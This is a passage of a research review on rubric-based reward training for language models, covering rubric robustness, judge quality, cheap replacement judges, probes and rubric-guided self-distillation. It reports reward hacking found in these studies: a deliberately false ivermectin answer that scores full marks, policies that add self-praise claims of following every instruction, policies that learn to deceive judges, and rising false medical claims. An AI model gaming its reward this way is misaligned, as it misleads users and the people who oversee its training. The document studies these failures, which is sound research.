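*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models write rubrics that reward dishonest answers. Each of its 169 tasks asks for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence for hospital patients.

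In this test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and an honest one prepared earlier. Claude Opus 5 then checks the designed answer against a list of permitted and forbidden claims. The rubric fails if the designed answer violates this list and scores at least as high as the honest one. For the ivermectin task, Claude Sonnet wrote a criterion that gave full credit for a probability of 0.0%. The designed answer, which was false, scored 100, and the honest one scored 36.

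On 150 tasks, eleven models' rubrics failed between 8% (Claude Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the time. On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three models had already failed on them, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed the lists of permitted claims never failed on those 45 tasks, which is partly to be expected because the final check used the same lists.

An instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. It lowered the failure rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was clearly larger than chance, and that result did not hold after correcting for three comparisons.

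The choice of checking model had a bigger effect. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores and changed only the model that made the final check. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol, so the exact rates mean little unless we know which model did the checking.

These figures also describe a risk rather than a result of training. The attacking model could read the rubric, while a policy normally has to find the rubric's gaps by trial and error.

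### Repairing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar attack to improve rubrics. In its method, RubricArmor, one model writes an answer that earns full marks but has a serious defect. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the defective answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

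With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge throughout, repairing the rubrics raised the share of answer pairs ranked correctly from 70.1% to 77.1%, averaged over nine test sets. The improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. The table shows each policy's win rate, corrected for length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares its answers with another model's.

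| Policy | Untrained | Rubrics written directly | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

For the two Qwen2.5 policies, the unrepaired rubrics gave less than a third of the gain. For Qwen3-4B, they gave about 70% of a small gain. Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The method also relies on language models to detect defects, and a mistake by the model that confirms the defects can end up in the rubric.

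### The rubric compared with the judge

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they changed both the rubric and the judge while keeping the policy and data the same. These runs used their full method, which also shows the policy some of the criteria early in training. Qwen3-32B was the judge in all but the two judge rows.

| Change | HealthBench score | Gain kept, HealthBench | Gain kept, LLMEval-Med |
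|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Judge: Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.9 | 77% | 75% |
| Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 66% | 50% |
| Rubric: vague criteria added | 49.8 | 80% | 83% |
| Rubric: contradictory criteria added | 49.3 | 78% | 72% |
| Rubric: half of the criteria removed | 48.1 | 75% | 61% |
| Rubric: all signs reversed | 8.2 | −46% | −30% |

Removing half of the rubric lowered HealthBench scores about as much as switching to the lenient judge Qwen3-30B-A3B. Using a judge no better than the untrained policy lowered them more than any of the moderate kinds of damage to the rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the rubric mattered more than the judge. Scores varied by 2.9 points across the four judges when they had a rubric, and were 8.2 points lower with generic criteria than with specific ones.

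The comparison is rough because there is no common unit for measuring how much worse a rubric or a judge has become. Deleting only a quarter of the criteria, or choosing an even smaller judge, would have made the rubric look less important relative to the judge. HealthBench's training and test rubrics also come from the same physicians' project, so damaging the training rubric is especially likely to lower the HealthBench score. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, the damaged criteria affected both the advice given to the policy and its reward, whereas changing the judge affected only the reward.

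None of these groups combined a damaged rubric with a weak judge. The two losses could add up, or one could make the other worse. For example, a vague criterion may do little harm under a judge with sound standards but much more under one that favours long answers. The reward's value therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for the rubric and the judge.

### Writing a rubric instead of copying one

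A copied rubric is worth little to someone whose own model can write one that works as well, even if the rubric matters a lot. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training on rubrics that several models wrote from the prompts alone. They also trained on physicians' rubrics and on rubrics that o3-mini wrote with access to a reference answer.

| Source of the training rubrics | HealthBench, 1,000 conversations |
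|---|---|
| No rubric, one overall rating | 23.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 31.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 31.9% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| Physicians | 34.8% |
| o3-mini, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Although Qwen 7B is about the same size as the policy, its rubrics produced 73% of the improvement that the physicians' rubrics did, and GPT-4o's produced 94%. The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, because physicians also wrote the test rubrics. On this evidence, someone with access to a good model would have gained less than a point by copying the physicians' rubrics.

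The reference answers helped more than the expert wording, raising the score with o3-mini's rubrics by 3.5 points. Turning the references into rubrics worked better than showing them to the judge or fine-tuning the policy directly on expert answers, which gave only 20.4%.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest when a self-written rubric will fall short. They had five models write rubrics directly from the question and kept GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the share of pairs ranked correctly ranged from 61.5% with GPT-4.1's rubrics to 85.4% with GLM-5.1's. On a set of difficult chat questions, the five models' results were within about 3 points of one another. This is probably because a model that can solve a problem can write the solution into the criteria. A rubric copied from a stronger model can therefore contain answers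 that the copier's model couldn't work out.

This may also help explain why judges did so much worse on RubricBench with their own rubrics than with human ones. A judge that misses the point of a question will probably miss it again when it writes the criteria. Unlike the RubricBench pairs, training prompts are not selected to mislead judges, so self-written rubrics should do better in training on average.

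Repairing a rubric reduces the value of a copy less than it might seem to, because the repair method is public. Yang and colleagues used an inexpensive model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, for every role except the judge, so a copier could repeat the process by paying for several rounds of model calls per prompt. But the copier can't easily reproduce penalties that a developer added after watching its own policies misbehave.

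Copying a rubric also becomes less useful as models improve. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics in the two large sets that Gunjal and colleagues published. Someone with a current model might do better to keep the questions and reference answers from those sets and have the model write new rubrics.

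## Building a replacement judge

Someone who has a rubric but not its judge can give the rubric to another model or train a model to judge as the original did. Training can bring a small judge into close agreement with a much larger one, sometimes using a few dollars' worth of labels. But judges that agree closely on existing answers have not reliably produced good policies.

### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

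A generative judge writes out its verdict, so developers can train it like any other language model. They usually start by training it to imitate the written judgments of a stronger model or a human expert. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer, often a rubric, and the verdict, sometimes with the reasoning behind it.

The next step is to train the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge grades the same answer several times, and a program rewards the attempts whose verdicts match a known label. The labels let the program check the verdicts even when it can't check the answers themselves.

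An early example is DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters that Liu, Wang and colleagues presented in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). It writes its own principles for each question, so it doesn't need a ready-made rubric. It then critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. To get examples for it to imitate, the researchers had existing models grade the same answers several times. They kept the judgments that gave the best answer the highest score, and dropped questions that the model got right every time as too easy. During reinforcement learning, a judgment earned +1 if it picked the best answer and −1 if it didn't.

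In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues gave judge models principles that had already led to correct judgments. On difficult chat questions, this raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-27B, the model they started from, from 59.1% to 68.0%, but raised GPT-4o's only from 76.1% to 77.8%. The weaker judge gained more from written criteria, as in the rubric experiments of Gunjal and colleagues.

DeepSeek-GRM had to generate its own criteria for judging an answer, whereas a copier's judge only has to apply a given rubric. Meta trained a judge for that task, described in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). It paid experts to mark each criterion as met or not met and to explain why. It then trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these judgments on about 5,000 prompts, followed by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, where the reward was the share of the model's verdicts that matched the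 experts'.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a rubric writer and a judge both trained from Qwen3-8B using only labels showing which of two answers was better. After imitation training, the judge learns while the writer stays fixed, then they swap, and the cycle repeats. Both earn a reward when the judge picks the preferred answer, and the judge earns another for addressing every criterion. Without that second reward, accuracy on a test of precise instructions fell from 41.9% to 25.6%.

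The table compares the three judges before and after each stage. The figures for DeepSeek-GRM and Rubric-ARM are average benchmark scores, and those for Meta's judge are F1 with human experts, times 100, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Judge | Label | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Another judge on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Best answer | 66.1 | 68.8 | 69.9 | GPT-4o: 71.3 |
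| Meta's judge | Verdict on each criterion | 51.5 | 65.6 | 72.8 | o3-mini: 72.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | Better of two answers | 58.9 | 70.1 | 74.8 | Two cheap commercial models: 71.3 |

The post-imitation figure for Rubric-ARM comes from Rubric-RM, an earlier system trained by imitation alone. In each row, imitation accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement, but it isn't indispensable. Reinforcement learning without it raised DeepSeek-GRM's score from 66.1 to 68.7, almost as much as imitation did.

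DeepSeek-GRM overtook GPT-4o only when it judged each item several times and a second model discarded the less reliable judgments. It then scored 72.0 with 8 judgments per item and 72.8 with 32. Liu and colleagues tested it only on benchmarks and left using it to train policies for later work.

### From a better judge to a better policy

He and colleagues used their judge to train a policy that also started from Llama 4 Maverick. The share of answers that met every criterion, as graded by o3-mini, rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. They say that policies exploited the untrained judge more easily, but they give an example rather than scores, so it is unclear how much of the 6.7-point gain came from training the judge.

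The trained judge alone did not stop reward hacking. Early policies added claims that they had followed every instruction, so He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against such claims and one against answers that are cut off. Without these criteria, the policy again wrote self-praise and overlong answers.

Their reward is also unusually demanding for a judge, because an answer earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has seven criteria and the judge passes each met criterion 90% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect answer would earn the reward only 48% of the time. The policy trained with this rule still outperformed one trained on the share of criteria met, which scored 53.6%. The test may have favoured the all-or-nothing rule, since it also counts only answers that meet every criterion.

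Rubric-ARM's judge can't supply a verdict on each item of a weighted rubric, because it only picks the better of two answers. To turn its choices into rewards, Xu and colleagues had it compare each sampled answer with one that the model being trained wrote without random sampling. They ran each comparison in both orders to cancel any position bias, so an answer could earn 0, 0.5 or 1. Training with these rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on tests of instruction following and chat from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1, another trained judge, supplied the rewards.

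### Close agreement, failed policies

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale trained policies for much longer, against judges whose agreement with a reference judge they had measured. The reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores they treated as the truth. It rated answers from 0 to 9 for overall quality, which gave about 164,000 examples for training Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

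They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also gives large differences between scores more weight than small ones. The table shows alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote the rubrics, one for each instruction.

| Qwen3-14B as judge | Without rubrics | With rubrics |
|---|---|---|
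| Not fine-tuned | 41.7 | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the reference judge's scores | 87.8 | 89.7 |

This is one of the most direct measurements of what a rubric's text is worth to someone who copies it. Adding the rubrics alone closed 40% of the gap between the lowest and highest figures, and fine-tuning alone closed 96%. Once the judge had been fine-tuned on the scores, the rubrics added only 1.9 points. They might have helped more if the judge had given a verdict on each criterion instead of combining everything into one rating.

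The Meta and Yale researchers then trained three small policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. When judges gave a score directly, the policies' rewards climbed, usually to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak, as Gao and colleagues had found with conventional reward models. Rubrics did not prevent the decline, and policies trained with the judge at 89.7 still hacked the reward.

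Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reason before giving a score. Some first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's full reasoning, then had reinforcement learning with a reward that fell with the square of the scoring error. Others had only the reinforcement learning. The last column shows how the reference judge's scores for the policies changed late in training.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' later scores from the reference judge |
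|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, direct score, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | fell |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | rose |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | rose |

However, the policies with rising scores had learned to deceive judges, so their scores show that the small judges were faithful copies of GPT-OSS-120B but don't show that the answers were good.

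Agreement did not predict which judges were faithful in this sense. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet policies trained with them had opposite results. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics failed despite having the highest agreement in the table. The researchers measured agreement on 738 examples with answers from models that had never trained against these judges. A judge that has learned only which familiar answers get high scores may score unfamiliar ones quite differently from the reference judge. Imitating the reference judge's reasoning probably helps because the new judge learns more of how the reference judge reaches its scores.

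The length of the reasoning also mattered. Judges trained on short, medium and long reasoning wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Policies trained with the short-reasoning judges hacked the reward more severely than those trained with the medium-reasoning judges, which did worse than those trained with the long-reasoning judges.

GPT-OSS-120B is an open model, so the researchers could read all of its reasoning. Someone who can collect only the original judge's verdicts or scores would have to use one of the training methods that failed here.

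### A judge for $2.43

The judge that Xie and colleagues built needed far fewer labels. They had already found that small models' written verdicts are much less accurate than verdicts read from the same models' internal activity. To read them, they give the model the question, the answer and one criterion, and record the hidden state, a list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes at the last token. A linear classifier, called a probe, turns this list into a probability:

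$$p_j = \sigma(a^\top h_j + b)$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state for criterion $j$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights $a$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged. The probability $p_j$ replaces the yes-or-no verdict $c_j$ in the reward.

The probe helped the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model mainly by reducing leniency. On science rubrics, 33.7% of the model's written verdicts were false positives compared with GPT-4o's. With the probe, that share fell to 6.7%, while false negatives rose from 4.2% to 9.0%. Fine-tuning the same model to write better verdicts helped less, reaching a macro-F1 of 0.71 compared with the probe's 0.84.

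Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o give 3,766 verdicts on 500 answers for the judge they used in training, which cost about $2.43. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 of Gunjal and colleagues' science prompts, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o graded the trained models on 100 other prompts. The macro-F1 figures for the probes come from versions trained on more labels than the judge used in these runs.

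| Training judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Policy's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| Probe on 0.6B model | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Probe on 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Probe on 4B model | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Probe on 8B model | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| Written verdicts by 8B model | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

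The best policy came from the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Grading took 2.3 hours of judge time with that probe and 25 hours with the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts. Because much of the grading ran in parallel, the whole training run was only about a fifth shorter.

The lead over the written-verdict judge, 0.643 against 0.594, is uncertain. The confidence intervals overlap widely and, as in the earlier judge comparisons, leave out variation between training runs. The written-verdict judge also had not learned from GPT-4o's labels, so the comparison shows the value of a few labels at least as much as that of a small model.

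The larger probes agreed better with GPT-4o on fixed answers but trained worse policies. Saturation is a likely cause, at least for the largest. Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of four answers from the end of each of three runs. The probe on the 8-billion-parameter model scored every answer above 0.95, which left GRPO almost no differences to compare. The best probe scored all four answers that high in only one group. But saturation can't explain why the best probe beat the written verdicts, because the verdicts' scores varied about three times as much within a group as the probe's did.

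Even the best probe seems to have been scoring the policy much too high by then. Its rewards in the eight groups averaged 0.91, while GPT-4o gave the finished policy 0.64 on the test prompts. The gap is large, though the two figures come from different questions and eight groups is a small sample.

In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, a member of the research team preferred the policy trained with the best probe in 72 cases and the untrained model in 6. The rest were tied or unclear. Nobody made the same comparison with the policy trained on written verdicts. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the probe-trained policy scored 38.8%, compared with 33.5% for the untrained model.

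### Why the cheap judge seemed to work

Xie and colleagues built a useful judge with 500 labelled answers. The Meta and Yale team used about 164,000 examples, but most of their judges eventually failed. Differences between the two studies could explain these results.

| | Xie and colleagues | Liu and colleagues (Meta and Yale) |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge learned to copy | GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion | GPT-OSS-120B's overall score from 0 to 9 |
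| Prompts | Science questions | General requests |
| Policy training | 800 steps, 25,600 answers | Up to 1,200 steps, at least 1.2 million answers |
| Source of labels and final scores | GPT-4o for both | GPT-OSS-120B for both |

A verdict on one criterion is a narrower target than an overall score, which requires the replacement judge to reproduce all of the reference judge's standards. The science rubrics spell out many of those standards, so the probe only had to learn how to apply them.

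The difference in training length is much larger than the difference in step counts. Xie and colleagues' policy generated 32 answers per step, while the Meta and Yale policies generated at least 1,024. By the end of training, the Meta and Yale policies had generated at least 48 times as many answers, which gave them far more chances to find faults in the judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' long medical run, too, the weak judge looked as good as the strong one at first. Xie and colleagues compared their policies at a single checkpoint, so the results don't show whether the probe-trained policy was still improving.

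Both studies used the same model to label the judge's training data and to grade the policies. This is a sensible way to measure how well a judge has been copied, but if a policy exploits a weakness that the copy shares with the original, the final score counts the exploit as success. Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o against GPT-5 on 100 existing answers, and the two agreed well (macro-F1 of 0.85), but they didn't regrade the trained policies as part of this check. In *AdvancedIF*, the labels came from people and the final scores from o3-mini, so a policy that had only learned the judge's errors would have been less likely to score well.

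Both results could hold if a low-compute copy of the judge can support a short training run on specific criteria but fails in a long one. Nobody has tested the probe over a million answers, or trained the Meta and Yale judges to give verdicts on single criteria, so it isn't clear whether the type of verdict or the length of training mattered more.

A copier could keep a cheap judge accurate for longer by retraining it on newly labelled answers. A probe trained on one kind of answer does worse on others. When Xie and colleagues added answers by two unfamiliar models to the test set, their probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.74. A policy's answers also change during training, so a fixed probe could lose accuracy in the same way. At the price Xie and colleagues paid, labelling 500 new answers every 100 steps would cost about $20 over an 800-step run. They kept their probe fixed, so retraining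 remains untested, and it would work only while the copier can still get labels from the original judge.

### Matching a judge and surpassing it

If a copier measures a replacement judge by its agreement with the original, a perfect copy gets the best possible score, and any correction of the original's mistakes counts as an error. To build a better judge, and to know that it is better, the copier needs information that didn't come from the original.

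Human labels are one source of training data for a replacement judge. The *AdvancedIF* judge, trained on such labels, began well below o3-mini and finished level with it, without learning from o3-mini. It scored 0.728 against o3-mini's 0.723, a difference too small to show that it had become better. The labels were expensive because experts had to go through every criterion for thousands of prompts.

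Existing preference labels can filter a stronger model's judgments. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write rubrics for 41,388 pairs of answers and score each answer separately, without seeing which one people or other models had preferred. They kept the 73% of cases where its scores agreed with the preference. They then trained a rubric writer and a judge, each with 4 billion parameters, to imitate these examples. The two models' average accuracy on reward model tests rose from 57.0% to 68.1%, compared with 71.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

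With five judgments per answer, the small judge reached 73.5% and surpassed the single judgments of the model it had imitated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash might also have improved with repeated judgments. If the small judge's errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, a majority vote of five would have been right about 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that it makes many of the same errors on every attempt.

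A judge can also check some criteria with a program. Liu and Wang let their judge run short programs to count words or search for forbidden terms. One test prompt required the letter p to appear at least 15 times, and the two answers had 16 and 13. Their judge counted correctly and preferred the right answer in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM's judge, with nearly the same criterion, chose the wrong one every time. Code can check length or format more reliably than a larger model that only reads the answer, but it can't tell whether a medical explanation is sound.

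A judge's better benchmark score still doesn't guarantee a better policy. Liu and Wang, who had both worked on Rubric-ARM, used its judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. That judge was the most accurate of the earlier rubric-based judges on their benchmarks, at 66.3%. Yet training with it lowered the model's average score from 53.9 to 51.8, while training the same model with their new judge raised the score to 56.6. The Rubric-ARM policy did better on a chat test but followed instructions less well. On one test, about a quarter of its answers ended with a summary or an assessment of the answer itself, compared with 2% for the untrained model.

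Xu and colleagues had obtained the opposite result with the same judge and starting policy. The share of prompts on which the policy strictly followed every instruction rose from 72.5% to 76.2% in their run, but fell from 72.1% to 63.4% in Liu and Wang's. Differences in the prompts, the length of the runs or how each team converted comparisons into rewards may explain this. A copier who downloads a ready-made judge can't assume it will train policies as well as it did for its developers.

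Training a rubric writer along with the judge can also move the rubrics away from those experts write. When Liu and Wang rewarded their writer for rubrics that led to correct choices, average accuracy rose by one point, but on instruction-following prompts the F1 score for overlap with expert criteria fell from 46.3 to 38.1. The writer dropped explicit requirements, such as answering entirely in Spanish, and added general ones, such as accuracy. Someone who already has a good rubric can avoid this problem by keeping it fixed and training only the judge.

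## Using a rubric without a separate judge

A copier can give the rubric as instructions to the model being trained, instead of finding or building a judge. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen-2.5-7B scored 33% on medical rubrics when it saw only the question, and 78% when the prompt also contained the rubric. But users don't send a rubric with their questions, so the model has to learn to write such answers without one.

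### A teacher that reads the rubric

Rezaei and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, turn this 45-point difference into a training signal. They use two copies of the same model. The student is the policy and sees only the question. The teacher also sees the rubric, and its weights never change. Each training step has three parts:

1. The student writes one answer.
2. The teacher reads the question, the rubric and the student's answer. It writes no answer of its own, but at each point in the student's answer it gives probabilities for the next token.
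3. The training program compares these with the student's own probabilities and adjusts the student to bring the two closer.

The quantity to minimise is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t}),\;\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,R,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $q$ is the question, $R$ the rubric, $T$ the length of the answer and $y_{<t}$ the part of it before token $t$. $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $D$ measures how far apart they are.

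Suppose a student answering the bicarbonate question has written "start with about 150 mEq". It might give a 10% probability to "over" as the next word and 60% to a full stop. The teacher, whose input specifies that the dose is for the first four hours, might give "over" 70%. Training then makes the student more likely to add the four-hour period. This doesn't require deciding whether the shorter sentence already met the criterion, which the two judges disagreed about.

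Rezaei and colleagues tested this method on four Qwen models against GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. GPT-5.4 graded the results. The gains are averages over the four models and two test sets per field.

| | Self-distillation | GRPO with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in medicine, points | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Average gain in science, points | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Answers per prompt in each pass | 1 | 16 |
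| Judge calls in training, medicine | 0 | about 1.0 million |
| Judge calls in training, science | 0 | about 1.6 million |

Most of these results come from single runs, and Rezaei and colleagues treat gaps of less than a point as ties. GPT-4o-mini is also an easy judge to beat because it often gives undeserved credit. When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, GRPO tied with training without a judge in medicine (36.7 against 36.8) and beat it in science (39.2 against 35.9). If GPT-OSS-120B is the original judge, a rubric used without a judge has a portability of about 1.0 in medicine and 0.5 in science.

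Self-distillation also led to fewer false claims than training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-5.4 checked the medical claims in answers to 300 HealthBench conversations. With the judge, false claims rose during training from about 5 to 17 per answer. With self-distillation, the student had no separate judge whose mistakes it could exploit, but false claims still rose from 5 to 9.

The method still needs a judge to choose a checkpoint. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the policy every 50 steps and reported the best checkpoint. Someone copying their medical setup would need about 3,000 gradings to do the same, far fewer than a million.

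### Where a judge still adds something

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba and two Chinese universities, got a less favourable result in *RELAY*. They trained two small Qwen3 models on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science rubrics. They tried self-distillation alone, GRPO with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, and a combination of the two. GPT-5.1 graded the trained models.

| Policy and test set | Untrained | Self-distillation | GRPO with a judge | Both |
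|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, medical questions | 34.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| 4B, medical questions | 48.6 | 56.1 | 58.4 | 64.4 |
| 1.7B, science questions | 47.8 | 49.3 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| 4B, science questions | 62.6 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench | 21.9 | 18.8 | 23.9 | 29.3 |
| 4B, HealthBench | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.5 | 42.6 |

On the medical questions, self-distillation gave about three quarters of GRPO's gain. On the science questions, it gave 29% of GRPO's gain for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. On HealthBench, it left both models worse than before training.

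Two other groups found that self-distillation outperformed GRPO. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) at Apple trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 HealthBench conversations. Four versions of self-distillation scored between 0.203 and 0.215, compared with 0.193 for GRPO and 0.169 for the untrained model. GPT-4.1 both supplied GRPO's rewards and graded the results, which should have helped GRPO. But GRPO hardly worked in this setup, gaining nothing on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and making a Llama model worse. Zhou and colleagues had gained 28.6 points with GRPO on the same 7-billion-parameter model, using more than twice as many HealthBench conversations. The Apple result is therefore weak evidence about how self-distillation compares with a well-tuned run that uses a judge.

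In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues at Yale (2026) trained a model to write rubrics, then gave the rubrics to the teacher. Their policy averaged 70.6 on six tests, mostly in science, compared with 69.6 for GRPO with rubrics. But GRPO scored 1.3 points higher on the test built from Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics.

For this kind of training, a rubric is more useful to copy than a reference answer. When Bablani and colleagues gave the teacher a reference answer instead of the rubric, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored no more than 0.172, barely above the untrained model. A reference answer is only one way of answering well, so it gives the teacher less to correct once the student has started differently. On the student's own answers, the rubric shifted the teacher's probabilities 1.7 times as much as the reference did.

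### Why the student falls short of its teacher

The student learns only part of what the teacher does with the rubric. At step 140 of one medical run, Zheng and colleagues' student scored 40.4, while the teacher, which could see the rubric as it wrote its answers, scored 90.5. Rezaei and colleagues estimate that their students closed about 20% of the gap in medicine and 11% in science.

A likely reason is that some of the teacher's advantage comes from information found only in the rubric. The teacher can copy "150 mEq" from a criterion, but the student has to work it out. The student can still learn from many such examples to give a time period with a dose, or a reason with a recommendation. Science rubrics often contain the result of a derivation, which would explain why the method does worse in science.

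A larger teacher doesn't close the gap either. In *OPD Before RL*, a 32-billion-parameter teacher with access to the rubric trained students of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training judge scored distillation alone below GRPO on all three test sets. On science questions, however, a second judge that had to quote evidence for its verdicts scored the 7-billion-parameter student higher after distillation (0.705) than after GRPO (0.651), so some of GRPO's lead there was probably undeserved credit. Distillation followed by GRPO scored highest, at 0.829.

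The rubric's text seems to help most early in training, and the judge's rewards can then improve the policy further. Zheng and colleagues took one policy at step 200 and continued training it on the judge's rewards, with and without the teacher. It gained another 5.1 points without the teacher and only 2.9 with it.

The rubric's text can also supply information that GRPO loses. Besides the loss from criteria that no answer in a group meets, *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that comes from adding up the points. In its example, a rubric has two criteria worth 3 points and two worth 1. Four answers earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points, so their advantages are +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. Only the two 4-point answers meet the third criterion, but training discourages both because their advantages are negative. This kind of loss affected more than a quarter of the prompts in one of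 the paper's medical runs.

Xia and colleagues keep the judge and use a teacher that reads the rubric to correct these cases. They report an average gain of 3.3 points over GRPO for Qwen3-4B. When Zheng and colleagues reproduced the method, it beat GRPO in three of four settings on the matching test questions and scored 2.2 points lower in the fourth.

### Showing the policy the criteria, then withdrawing them

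Zhou and colleagues deal with unmet criteria by letting the policy read some of them while it writes. They call the method RuscaRL and compare it to the scaffolding a teacher gives a pupil. In a group of $G$ answers, the share of the rubric that answer $i$ can draw on is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}\cdot\frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training. With their main settings ($G = 8$, $\alpha = 125$, $t_0 = 0.2$), the policy starts by writing one answer with the whole rubric in view, one with none of it, and six in between. Nearly all of this help disappears between 17% and 23% of the way through the run. The training program treats each answer as if the policy had written it from the question alone, so the policy learns to do without the criteria.

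With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the HealthBench score from 52.0 for ordinary rubric training to 56.4. Withdrawing the criteria is essential, because a related method that showed the policy every criterion throughout training reached only 36.8. Xia and colleagues object that the policy learns from answers it could write only with help, and may go wrong early in an answer once the help is gone. The usual statistical correction for this mismatch lowered the score to 44.8.

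Scaffolding still needs the judge, which supplies every reward. Each step took about 5,900 judge calls, which used more than half of the step's running time. Most of the gain came from ordinary rubric training. Scaffolding therefore helps a copier get more out of a rubric and a judge used together.

### The policy as its own judge

A model may recognise a good answer more easily than it can write one, especially when it has a rubric to check against. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. Another model extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for each goal. The judge was a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from before this training. It saw the criteria and a reference plan, which the model being trained did not see.

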